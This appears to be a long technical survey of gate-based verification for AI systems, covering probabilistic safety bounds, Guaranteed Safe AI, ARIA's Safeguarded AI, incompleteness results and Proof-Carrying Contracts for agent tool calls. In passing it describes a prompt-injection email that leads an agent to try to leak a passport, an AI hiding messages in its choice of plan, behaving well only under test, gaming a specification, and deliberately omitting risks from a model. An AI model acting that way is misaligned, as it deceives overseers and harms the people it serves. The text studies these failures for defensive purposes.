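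- A design-time proof shows that viable actions and the fallback keep the system safe, except with some small probability η.

There is also a technical condition on how the set behaves mathematically, which holds automatically when the number of possible actions is finite.

They prove that, at any one step, the highest probability with which any proposer can get a non-viable action executed equals the probability that the set contains such an action. This is because a proposer that knows everything can choose a non-viable action whenever the set contains one, and no proposer can choose one otherwise.

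To build the set, the gate first estimates a region of states that should contain the true one, and permits only actions that are viable throughout the region. If Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the estimated region during a run, and the gate calculates the set without random error, then

probability of a safety violation ≤ Γ + η.

With Γ = 0.01 and η = 0.001, for example, the bound is 1.1% for the whole run. It holds even if someone replaces the proposer mid-run with one designed to cause a crash. The estimate of the region needs care because errors in separate measurements add up. Wan and colleagues note that thirteen independent measurements, each with 95% confidence, are all correct only 51% of the time.

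The price is refused actions. Suppose the car is at 20 m/s and 68 m from the obstacle, and the gate doesn't know whether the road is wet. Accelerating is safe on a dry road, but on a wet one it would need 70.0 m. Let α be the probability that the gate's set contains an unsafe action on the wet road, and β the probability that it refuses to accelerate on the dry road. Let δ measure how well the sensors distinguish the two roads, from 0 for identical readings to 1 for readings that never overlap. Wan and colleagues prove that

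α + β + δ ≥ 1.

On the wet road, the gate allows acceleration with probability at most α. The sensor readings on the dry road can raise that probability by at most δ, so the gate must block at least a fraction 1 − α − δ of the harmless accelerations there. If α is 0.01 and the sensors cannot distinguish the two roads (δ = 0), the gate blocks at least 99% of them. With a sensor for which δ = 0.6, that minimum falls to 39%.

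The inequality applies only to actions that are safe in one possible world and unsafe in the other. At 68 m the car can brake in time on either road, so the gate can order braking without data on whether the road is wet or dry. It must do so before the distance falls below 66.7 m, because after that even full braking will not stop the car in time on the wet road. The designers could also rule out the wet road by letting the car operate only where they can show that the road is dry.

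Wan and colleagues offer theory but no experiments, and leave open how engineers should compute the viable actions. They also assume a single gate, so a car with separate gates for steering and braking would need further analysis. The guarantee depends mainly on the probability η, which in turn depends on the environment model. That model is a few equations for a car and would be much larger for an open-ended AI system. Under this theorem, a manufacturer could replace the driving network without re-certifying the gate, but new tyres with less grip would require a new proof.

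## Guaranteed Safe AI: a gatekeeper that demands proofs

A few equations can describe a braking car, but an AI system that runs an electricity grid or designs medicines can affect far more of the world. Several researchers have proposed gates for such systems too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave these proposals a shared name and structure.

Their argument starts from the limits of testing. Tests can reveal dangerous behaviour, but they cannot show that none remains. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only until it ends. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the developers of highly capable systems to supply a guarantee with three components:

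- A world model, which is their name for an environment model, describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate, which outsiders can audit, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

A verifier can certify a whole AI system before release. It can also act as a gatekeeper, checking each output as it arrives.

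Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already proposed building such assurance up from the hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips. In Dalrymple and colleagues' description of the plan, simple parts such as sensors and memory devices would come with proofs based on physical laws, and the proof for a larger machine would use the proofs for its parts. A part could also erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggested replacing some neural networks with ordinary programs, which are easier to verify.

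### From weak options to strong ones

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component by how much safety each option would provide if it worked. Each of the three components has its own scale, so a level 4 world model is not equivalent to a level 4 verifier.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
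| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Plain-language rules that an opaque AI system interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few simple properties | Random tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
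| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI assembles and people audit in full | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same search, starting where failures seem most likely |
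| 8 | | | The same search, with a known limit on what it has not yet covered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. For a formal proof, level 9 is enough, because people can read the proof checker, which they note can be a few hundred lines long, instead of the proof. Auditing would then stop at the checker, but people would still have to judge the world model and the specification by other means.

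Designers can also mix levels within one system, for example by using a rigorous model for its sensors and a weaker one for the people around it. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to answer many questions. Whether a molecule is toxic, for instance, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can work out from physical laws alone.

### Switching off a generator

A yes-or-no proof can establish safety only if the environment model rules out every bad outcome. An accurate model often cannot, because real equipment sometimes fails. A quantitative guarantee instead puts an upper limit on the probability of harm.

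Suppose an AI system manages a small grid with four generators of 50 megawatts each. It proposes to switch one off for an hour to save fuel. According to the environment model, demand will be between 80 and 95 megawatts, and each running generator has a probability of at most 0.001 of failing during the hour, independently of the others. The specification requires the probability of a shortage in any hour to be at most 0.0001.

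The three remaining generators supply 150 megawatts. If one fails, the other two still cover the highest demand, so a shortage requires at least two failures. There are three possible pairs, which gives

probability of a shortage ≤ 3 × 0.001² = 0.000003.

The AI system submits this calculation with its proposal. The verifier confirms it, and the gatekeeper sends the command. If the system had proposed switching off two generators, a single failure would have caused a shortage, so the bound would have been 2 × 0.001 = 0.002. That is twenty times the limit, so the gatekeeper would have refused.

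A gate that required proof that no shortage was possible would have rejected both plans. It would also have rejected leaving all four generators on, since three of them might fail. Using the probability bound instead lets the gate distinguish a reasonable plan from a reckless one.

The model gives probabilities for failures but only a range for demand, because the engineers may have no good basis for saying how likely each level of demand is. The proof must then hold for every value in the range. Uncertainty without known probabilities is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

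Somebody also has to choose the limit of 0.0001. Dalrymple and colleagues want the public to help set such limits, which express how often society will tolerate accidents of a given size. A written limit also gives regulators a specific figure to challenge.

The bound also depends on failures being independent. If a storm disables two of the three running generators together once every 5,000 hours, the chance of a shortage in an average hour is at least 0.0002, twice the limit.

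Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how such errors build up over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably satisfies the specification for n steps in the model will also do so in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.0001 and one step per hour, this is 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year. The real system may do much better than 42%, but the proof doesn't show it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest certifying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass re-certification or move to a safe mode.

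A run-time monitor can catch some errors sooner. Suppose demand reaches 105 megawatts halfway through the hour. Customers still have power, but the proof holds only for demand up to 95, and a single failure would now cause a shortage. The monitor reports the mismatch, and a backup controller takes over and restarts the fourth generator. The backup is needed because switching off the AI system alone would leave the grid without a controller.

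The backup needs its own certificate, which should rest on weaker assumptions because the backup takes over when the main model has failed. Its model might assume demand of up to 140 megawatts. With all four generators running, the grid could meet that demand even after one failure. But the grid remains vulnerable to a failure while the fourth generator is starting up, so the engineers would also have to account for that delay.

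### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, gave Dalrymple and colleagues feedback on their paper but doubts its main claims. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supports formal verification as one safety method among several but argues that its advocates promise too much.

He points out that even a small AI model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. This is a serious problem for certifying the network itself, but not for a gatekeeper.

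His objection to world models is harder to answer. He argues that proving a system safe according to a model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world. He would rather researchers asked directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not be a problem. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit.

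Writing down an assumption doesn't make it true, but it can make it much easier to check. In the grid example, an engineer could read the assumption that failures are independent, look through the records and find the storms. Moving the problem into the model helps if people can inspect the model more easily than they could inspect the AI system.

Critics also argue that proofs apply only to formal descriptions, and descriptions of the physical world are always approximate. Measuring the world's starting state in enough detail can be impractical too. Supporters answer that a model can be sound without being precise. The demand range of 80 to 95 megawatts doesn't predict any particular figure, but it is sound if demand always stays within it.

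A more cautious model can also block useful actions, though. If the engineers widened the range to 105 megawatts, one failure could cause a shortage, the bound would rise to 0.003, and the gatekeeper would block the shutdown of even one generator. The dispute is therefore largely about whether engineers can find models that are both sound and narrow enough to allow useful work.

Another reason for optimism, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, is that an AI system able to carry out a complicated plan against humanity would need to predict the world well, so accurate models should be possible by the time such systems exist. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a system planning an attack needs to predict the results of one plan, while a safety proof has to cover everything an AI might be allowed to do. The system's predictions could also come from a neural network that nobody can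 read. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or readability.

The specification can fail even if the model is perfect. If "shortage" means that demand exceeds supply, the AI system could prevent one by disconnecting a neighbourhood, which lowers demand. A more capable system is more likely to find such gaps when it searches for ways to satisfy a rule. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using other AI systems to look for these gaps, and writing rules for the whole installation instead of for parts that are hard to define.

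A proposal can also carry information that the specification doesn't cover. If 1,024 schedules are equally acceptable, the system's choice among them could encode a hidden ten-bit message, perhaps to another AI system. One suggested remedy is to require a proof that only one solution exists, so that the system can only provide that solution or decline. But many practical tasks have more than one good solution, so the rule would have to be stricter than the task requires.

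### Software, machines, biology and persuasion

The objections to world models are weakest for purely digital actions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that translates a program from one language to another. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to avoid certain kinds of security flaw. Programming languages can have exact definitions, so the environment model mainly has to cover the allowed inputs and what an attacker can do. The specification may still be incomplete and the hardware may still fail, but nobody has to model a human body or an economy. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software and denies only that this can replace other work on AI safety.

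The objection still partly applies to engineered machines. Engineers can limit where a machine operates and add generous margins, but the wet road is still a problem if they leave it out of the model. The owner also has to know that the certificate belongs to this machine, and that nobody has since changed its software or fitted a faulty part.

In biology, the feasibility of a proof depends on what the gatekeeper has to check. Hatfield-Dodds criticises the idea of requiring a DNA synthesis machine to prove that its DNA is safe for humans, which he says would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". It would be easier to restrict the machine to sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Comparing each order with the list is a digital task, although engineers must still prevent anyone from bypassing the check or tampering with the machine.

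The approved list leaves the scientific judgement to the board, and it would block any useful new sequence until the board had reviewed it. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious system that would calculate whether a new sequence's risk was below a set limit. Hatfield-Dodds's objection still applies to that system. Supporters have suggested narrower tests, such as proving that a virus's proteins cannot get it into a human cell. Such a test could reject helpful gene therapies, and it would not address other harms, such as those from toxins.

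The case for a gatekeeper is weakest for persuasion. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do next, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A cautious model could account for every possible reaction, but then the gatekeeper would block almost every message. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule against advice that the AI system itself believes is harmful, but engineers would need a reliable way to read the system's beliefs to enforce it. Supporters of gatekeepers have conceded that the method is a poor fit for open-ended conversation.

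### What ARIA has funded and changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as the first director. ARIA originally planned to combine scientific models and mathematical proofs into a gatekeeper for other AI systems. It hoped to offer the kind of quantitative safety guarantees people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. The work began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

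The original plan had three strands: modelling tools, machine learning and real-world applications. ARIA intended to give one non-profit £18 million for the machine-learning work, but cancelled the funding in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the leading companies' AI systems were improving faster than he had expected. He now thought many of the capabilities the programme needed would soon arrive without a dedicated team.

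In 2026, ARIA also dropped a planned second round of grants for physical applications and shifted its main focus to cybersecurity, but it let the first-round projects finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the applications were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That strategy was based on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA concluded had proved false.

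Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gave a further reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026. Ammann judged that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems behind it. Hatfield-Dodds had raised a related problem in his talk, that a company can turn a restricted AI tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer.

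The £18 million went to the modelling tools. ARIA lists 22 projects on the theory behind them, 15 active and seven closed. Together they aim to develop a mathematical language for environment models, specifications and certificates that both people and AI systems can use. Ammann also describes plans for a database that would store a theorem only if it came with a proof, so every stored theorem would be true if the checker and its axioms were sound.

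One applications team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. It is now working with companies to build and test products. In its accounts, ARIA describes research, models and tools under development, but does not report any gatekeeper controlling a working grid or supply chain. Ammann still lists a main controller with a monitor and a certified backup as a possible application.

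The cybersecurity work is more immediate. ARIA is funding eight projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The funding call, described in Innovate UK Business Connect's notice *ARIA*, offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that would build verified software, and £2 million to £3 million to a team that would attack it. ARIA opened a further call on 4 September 2026, with a first deadline of 31 October. Teams must state their assumptions about attackers, work in eight-week cycles and submit their software to attack by an outside team, which can expose assumptions that the proofs depend on.

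Ammann expects the trusted base to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI systems take over the search for proofs, so the programme is also funding ways to help people find hidden assumptions and missing cases. She acknowledges that how much AI can help still depends partly on its reliability and alignment. An AI assistant that wrote the grid model and left out the storms, by mistake or on purpose, could still produce a certificate that a correct checker would accept.

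## A theorem about what a fixed verifier cannot certify

A gate may refuse a safe action because its environment model is too cautious, because nobody found a proof in time, or because no proof exists. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that every fixed verifier has this last problem once actions become complex enough, and that the remedy is to attach a proof to each action. Hasan's theorem is correct, but neither conclusion follows from it.

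### Hasan's theorem and its proof

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a bit string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, so at least one string of each length has no program shorter than itself.

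Hasan encodes an AI decision as a string x containing the input, the system's output and the specification. The compliance predicate P(x) is true if the output satisfies the specification on that input. For a car, the input could be a sensor record, the output a command to accelerate, and the specification a minimum stopping distance.

The verifier works within a formal theory T, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference. Hasan assumes that T is sound, meaning that everything provable in it is true, and that a program can list its proofs one after another. The theorem is that once n is large enough, T contains no proof of any statement of the form

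P(x) and K(x) > n.

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Assume that T contains proofs of such statements for arbitrarily large n.
2. For one of these n, write a program that lists the proofs in T until it reaches one that establishes "P(x) and K(x) > n" for some particular x. The program then prints that x.
3. The program consists of a fixed part of c bits, which holds the rules of T and the search procedure, plus the number n, which takes up only about log n bits.
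4. Since this program prints x, K(x) is at most c plus a small multiple of log n.
5. But T is sound, so K(x) really is greater than n. For large n this is impossible, because n grows much faster than log n.

For example, if the fixed part takes 100,000 bits and n is a million, the program is slightly longer than 100,000 bits. Yet it would print a string that no program of up to a million bits can print.

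### Compliance plays no part in the proof

None of these steps depends on what P means. Without "P(x) and", the same argument shows that T contains no proof of "K(x) > n" for large n, a theorem Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. A conjunction is unprovable if either part is, so Hasan's theorem holds for any P.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant actions of high complexity. This conclusion requires P(x) on its own to be unprovable for some of those actions, which the theorem does not show.

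The rule "the last bit of x is 0" is a simple counterexample. Half the strings of every length comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant strings are plentiful. T can prove P(x) for every compliant string from its last bit alone, however complex the other bits are. T cannot prove that those other bits are complex, but a gate doesn't need that proof.

Many practical rules work the same way. A car's sensor record may contain a million bits of noise, but proving that the car may accelerate requires only putting its speed and distance into the braking formula. In general, if a program can compute whether P(x) is true, and T includes enough arithmetic to describe the computation, a record of the computation can serve as the proof.

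Hasan's conclusion does hold for some specifications. One example is a rule that an encryption key must not be printable by any program half its length or shorter. Almost all long keys comply. But for a long enough key, a proof of compliance would also prove K(x) > n for an n beyond T's limit, so T can certify only finitely many keys. The limit applies here because the specification is about complexity.

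### What attaching a proof changes

Hasan's remedy is to include a proof in x and have the verifier check it. But Hasan already defines a formal verifier as a program that takes a statement and a proof and checks whether the proof is valid. A checker of attached proofs is therefore also a fixed verifier, and nobody can attach a proof of P(x) if none exists in T.

The producer could use a stronger theory, but the checker would then have to accept that theory's axioms. The checker would become a fixed verifier for the stronger theory, which has its own unprovable truths.

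Attached proofs have advantages that do not depend on Hasan's theorem. They shift the work of searching to the producer, as Necula and Lee's did in 1996. A verifier searching alone might have to try about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates before it found a proof of 1,000 bits. It would also need a time limit, because its search never ends when no proof exists, and any limit may cut off a search that would have succeeded.

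### Claims about everything a program will ever do

Some true safety claims are unprovable, and the clearest examples concern all of a program's future behaviour. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that if a consistent theory includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its proofs, then some statement can be neither proved nor disproved in the theory.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* gives the usual proof, which constructs a statement G equivalent to "G has no proof in T". If T is sound, G cannot have a proof in T, because a proof would make G false. G is therefore true but unprovable in T. Its negation is false, so a sound theory cannot prove that either.

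The same idea gives a safe agent that T cannot certify. The agent searches through the proofs in T and transfers a client's money if and only if it finds a proof that it will never do so. If T contained such a proof, the agent would find it and transfer the money, and T would have proved something false. Since T is sound, no such proof exists, so the agent never transfers the money. T can still prove that the agent makes no transfer in its first thousand steps, because the proof can go through those steps one by one.

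Rice's theorem, from 1953, is about deciding rather than proving. If a property depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

This covers safety because, for any harmless calculation, we can write a program that runs it and then deletes the client's files. The program is safe only if the calculation never finishes. A perfect safety verifier could therefore be used to determine whether any given calculation finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

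Rice's theorem rules out a method that can decide whether any given program is safe, but people can still prove particular programs safe. The theorem also matters less for a single payment than for an action that starts another program, such as loading a packet filter. Necula and Lee dealt with this by allowing only forward jumps in their filters, so every filter had to finish.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues also look for systems that escape the limit. One option is to take parts proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. Another is to test every input of a system that always finishes. For 300-bit inputs, which hold fewer than 40 characters of ordinary text, that would take about 10⁹⁰ tests.

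Melo and colleagues' less demanding option is to run a computable judge on each output and replace any output it rejects with an approved default. This gate removes the need to predict everything the AI system might do. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge, which is the problem of adequacy.

### Finite systems and the cost of checking them

Rice's theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory. Agarwal (2026) notes in *No Certificate for Alignment* that the theorem does not strictly apply to deployed language models, which have fixed context windows and limited numerical precision. A complete check of these models is possible in principle but may take far too long.

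*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects several results of this kind. Verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For one idealised type of transformer, the design behind most language models, the memory needed for verification can grow exponentially. Großmann points out that these are worst-case results, so a particular restricted system may still be easy to verify.

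*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves a similar result by turning a logical formula with true-or-false variables into a system that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest. The system is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is always true. Checking that a formula is always true is coNP-complete, a class of hard problems, so checking perfect safety is at least as hard.

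A single unsafe input is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but a safety certificate has to prove that no such input exists, and that proof may be very long. If every safe system had a proof that a checker could verify quickly, the problem classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most experts doubt. Having the producer find the proof does not help when even the shortest one is too long to check.

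Yao's proof covers only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, so it does not support the paper's claim that the barrier also applies at the error rates high-stakes uses require, such as one in a billion. An error rate of one in a billion is below 2⁻ᵐ only if m is at most 29, which allows about 537 million inputs, few enough for a computer to test them all. For longer inputs, three billion random tests without a failure would give about 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. Such tests would not be a proof, and they would not protect against an attacker who chooses the inputs.

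Yao also argues that safe systems take up zero volume in the space of possible systems, so training will almost never find one. The theorem about training assumes this zero volume. Yao offers a separate proof of it, but that proof treats a network's safety margin as a continuous function of its parameters. If the margin is continuous, a network with some margin to spare stays safe under any small enough change to its parameters, so the safe networks around it fill a nonzero volume. In Yao's experiment, 0.372% of 50,000 random systems met a looser safety threshold.

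### Verifiers that only ask questions

Agarwal argues that a verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and tractability, but not all three. A verifier is tractable if its running time is at most polynomial in the system's size. Part of the argument is that a tractable verifier can test only finitely many inputs, so a bad system could behave well on every input tested.

Agarwal's example is a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is greater than a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. If a verifier tests only the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, every aligned system gives the same answers as a misaligned one with θ = 0.06. A sound verifier must then refuse to certify any of the aligned systems.

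But a verifier that can read θ can simply compare it with 0.05. Agarwal's definitions give the verifier the system itself, while this part of the proof assumes that the verifier learns about the system only by testing inputs. Unless P = NP, the three-way conflict still holds for neural networks in general because of the NP-completeness result, but that does not mean every network is hard to verify.

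*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* makes a similar assumption. It describes a system that behaves well on the inputs the verifier examines and badly on all others, and argues that every practical verifier has this weakness because nobody can examine infinitely many inputs. But a proof can cover infinitely many cases without examining each one. The proof that the square of every whole number is at least zero does this, and so did Necula and Lee's packet-filter proofs.

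The same paper objects to Melo and colleagues' use of finite systems. It argues that a self-modifying AI system might end up in any finite configuration, and that no program can decide in general whether a rule holds in all of them. This follows from Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950. But a gate for one machine needs a proof only about its own environment model, and the paper accepts that a single finite structure can be checked, though this may take an extremely large amount of computation.

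### Refused actions and stronger axioms

These limits can make a sound gate refuse admissible actions, either because no proof exists or because the proof is too long to find or check, but they cannot make it run an inadmissible one.

Agarwal showed this pattern in a small neural network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. Agarwal trained the network to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region, then applied bound propagation to ten boxes of increasing size within it. The method certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region and returned "inconclusive" for those covering 64% or more. For the whole region, it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002.

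These refusals do not show how much safe behaviour the verifier missed. The network was only 95% accurate, so it may have broken the rule in parts of the larger boxes. Some of the other refusals may have come from loose bounds, which a verifier can often tighten by splitting a box into smaller ones.

The theorems also do not show that a gate will refuse anything people need. Nobody needs an agent that searches for a proof that it will behave well and then misbehaves if it finds one. When a useful action is hard to certify, the producer can often change it to make the proof easier. For example, a packet filter can test a packet's length before reading further.

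A designer can also add axioms to T so that more admissible actions have proofs and the gate can accept them. But if a new axiom is false, the gate may run an inadmissible action that has a formally valid proof, so every new axiom adds to the trusted base. The designer also needs grounds outside T for believing that T is sound, because by Gödel's second theorem a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove even its own consistency.

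## Proof-Carrying Contracts: a proof for every tool call

An agent that books hotel rooms will rarely come near these limits, because it needs only a line or two of arithmetic to prove that a room fits the budget. Most of the difficulty is in making sure that the arithmetic is about the client's real money and is still true when the payment goes out. Proof-Carrying Contracts, the system that Ciliberto and colleagues published in October 2026, is largely an attempt to spell out everything this requires.

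An agent in this system acts only through tools, which are operations such as paying a merchant, sending an email or searching a database. Each request to use a tool must come with a proof. Between the agent's requests, the gate, called the Airlock, repeatedly runs its own control step, which can wait, correct a problem or close the contract.

### A trip for 2,000 euros

The main example adds a visa to the three-night trip on a budget of 2,000 euros. The gate holds the client's money in escrow until the contract ends. The contract has these terms:

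- Spending, including fees, never exceeds 2,000 euros.
- The traveller's passport goes to nobody but the consulate.
- The agent books a hotel only if the gate has recorded a rating of at least 7 for it.
- The contract closes within 30 days of signing.

If the consulate refuses the visa or time runs short, the control step closes the contract and refunds the client. Both parties agree on an expert to rate the hotels, who could be a human reviewer or a language model with a fixed prompt. Pending ratings do not count.

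Suppose the agent finds a room for the first night at 900 euros, asks the expert about the hotel and gets an 8. It requests the booking with a proof that 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000 and 8 ≥ 7. The checker accepts the proof, and the gate records 900 euros as spent and pays.

For the second night, the agent picks a room at 1,200 euros, which would bring the total to 2,100. No valid proof exists for this booking, so a sound checker will reject any proof the agent submits. The agent then finds rooms at 500 euros for each of the two remaining nights, which brings the total to 1,900.

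It also sends the passport to the consulate, as the contract allows. Then an email arrives, supposedly from one of the hotels, asking for a copy of the passport. Security researchers call this prompt injection, because the attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. The agent follows the instructions and asks the gate to send the passport to the hotel.

The gate keeps a record, Sent, of which documents have gone to which recipients, and the specification requires

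Sent ⊆ Allowed,

where Allowed is the list of permitted pairs. The pair (passport, hotel) is not on the list, so the agent has no proof to offer and the passport stays where it is. The attacker could still do some damage within the terms, for example by talking the agent into a worse hotel with a rating of 7.

Once the consulate grants the visa, the agent calls a settlement tool with a proof that it has booked every night and obtained the visa. The gate then pays out the escrow. The client cannot block the payment at this point, so the contract also protects whoever supplied the agent.

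### Admissible calls and impossible ones

Ciliberto and colleagues describe the system by a state s, which contains the facts that matter to the contract, such as the amount spent, the documents sent and the time. The specification is a condition C(s). Each tool T has an environment model D_T, where D_T(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i, starting in state s, may pass through state s′. The call is admissible in state s if both of these are true:

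1. D_T(i, s, s′) holds for at least one state s′.
2. C(s′) holds for every state s′ for which D_T(i, s, s′) holds.

The states s′ include states in the middle of a call, such as after a payment has gone out but before the provider has replied. If the gate has recorded b euros as spent and the agent requests a payment of up to q more, then in the model the record can stay at b or rise to b + q. If the budget holds beforehand, the payment is admissible exactly when b + q ≤ 2,000.

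The first condition may look too obvious to write down, but without it an agent could get an impossible call accepted. The settlement tool shows how. Its designers start with a tool that pays out the escrow, and remove from its model every starting state in which the agent has not reached the goal:

new model = Goal(s) and D_T(i, s, s′).

Before the visa arrives, the new model allows no outcomes. The second condition is then vacuously true, because there is nothing to check. With that condition alone, the agent could prove it on the first day and collect the escrow. Fulton and Platzer's algorithm had the same weakness when it ran out of candidate models. The first condition prevents the agent from collecting early, because a call with no allowed outcome fails it.

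The first condition does not guarantee that the call will succeed or even finish. For example, the allowed outcomes can include a booking request that never gets an answer.

### States the agent cannot rule out

The agent sees only part of the state, which Ciliberto and colleagues call the view. The view can leave out private information, such as the contents of a document. Several different states can produce the same view, and the agent cannot tell which of them is real, so its proof has to work for all of them. If v is the view, the agent must prove:

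for every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s), the call is admissible in s.

A state is active if the contract has started but not yet closed. The agent may assume C(s), meaning that nobody has broken the contract so far, because the gate ensures this from the start.

Hiding spending to protect the client's privacy makes it harder for the agent to prove that a payment is safe. If the view did not show how much the agent had spent, the agent would know only that the total was at most 2,000 euros, and it could not prove that a payment of even one euro was safe. If the view showed 900 euros in hotel bookings but hid a visa fee that the contract capped at 100 euros, the agent would have to allow for the full 100 and could spend at most 1,000 on the next room.

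Ciliberto and colleagues prove that if a gate works from the same view and models and never admits a call that might break the contract, then every call it admits meets this condition.

### Changes between the check and the call

The second payment that broke the budget of 500 is an example of what programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which something changes between check and execution. AI agents are particularly exposed to it because they can take a long time to decide what to do. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) measures the problem in agents with a set of 66 realistic tasks. Combining rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes and fused tools reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%.

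*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a later study that found the problem in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change after the agent has planned what to click.

In Proof-Carrying Contracts, each request names the view it relies on and the number n of control steps that its proof allows for. Ciliberto and colleagues call the statement to prove a delayed obligation:

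for all active states s and s′, if View(s) = v, C(s) holds, and at most n control steps can lead from s to s′, then the call is admissible in s′.

The gate keeps running control steps while the agent looks for a proof and the checker examines it. The gate does not run the call if more than n steps have passed since the view, or if another of the agent's calls has run since then. An accepted proof can be used for only one call.

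The travel budget changes only when the agent spends money, so its proofs keep well. A budget for rented computers is harder, because the bill rises while the agent thinks. Ciliberto and colleagues use a specification that always leaves enough money to shut the computers down:

bill + charging rate × shutdown time ≤ budget.

Suppose the budget is 100 euros, the bill is 40 euros so far and shutdown takes up to 5 minutes. The computers cost at most 2 euros a minute, and each control step waits 3 minutes, so the bill can rise by 6 euros per step. The agent proposes to start more jobs, which would raise the rate to 5 euros a minute and the shutdown reserve to 25 euros.

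With n = 5, the bill could reach 70 before the new jobs start, and 70 + 25 = 95 is within the budget. With n = 6, it could reach 76, and the total of 101 would be over the budget. The agent therefore has up to 15 minutes to find a proof and get it through the checker.

But if the bill really has reached 70 by then, the control step will stop all the jobs as soon as they start, so the agent's call will be safe but achieve nothing. It does this because another 3 minutes at the new rate would bring the bill to 85, leaving only 15 euros for a shutdown that could cost 25.

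### Seven assumptions and two theorems

The compliance theorem states that the specification holds from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. The world-safety theorem states the same about what happens in the world, such as how much money actually leaves the client's account. Both theorems rest on the following assumptions.

| Assumption | What must be true | Needed for compliance | Needed for world safety |
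|---|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | Any statement whose proof the checker accepts is true | Yes | Yes |
| Coverage | Each tool's model includes every state that the real tool can pass through | Yes | Yes |
| Control | The control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the specification, and never breaks it afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| Execution integrity | The gate runs as designed, and runs exactly the call whose proof it checked | Yes | Yes |
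| Fidelity | The state remains a true description of the world | No | Yes |
| Adequacy | If a state satisfies the specification and truly describes the world, the world is safe | No | Yes |
| Isolation | The agent can affect the system only through the gate | To cover every agent | To cover every agent |

Ciliberto and colleagues prove compliance by induction, going through the gate's operations in order:

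1. The contract begins inactive, because nobody has inspected the system when the parties sign. The first control step either activates it in a state that satisfies the specification or leaves it inactive, in which case no call ever runs.
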